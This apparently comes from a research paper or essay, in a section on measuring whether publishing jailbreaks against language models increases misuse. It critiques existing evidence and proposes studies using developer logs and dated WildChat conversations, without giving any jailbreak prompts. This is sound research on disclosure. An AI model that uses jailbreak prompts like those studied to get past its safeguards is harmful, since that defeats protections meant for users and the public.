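### Measuring what publication does

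Creo and colleagues have no data on misuse before and after a jailbreak's publication, so they can't show that academic papers have caused the harm they fear. Shen and colleagues measured how quickly prompts spread between websites, not whether publication increases misuse. Attacks increase after software flaws become public, which gives some reason for concern, but jailbreaks work differently from software flaws and get fixed differently.

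Developers are best placed to measure the effect of publishing a jailbreak. They could count attempts to use it, including reworded versions, before publication, between publication and the patch, and after the patch. They would also need to track similar unpublished attacks, since misuse might have risen anyway. Researchers could do a smaller study of older prompts using WildChat's dated conversations, counting exact copies of each prompt before and after it first appeared online. These counts would show whether publication led people to use a jailbreak, but not whether anyone used the answers to do harm.
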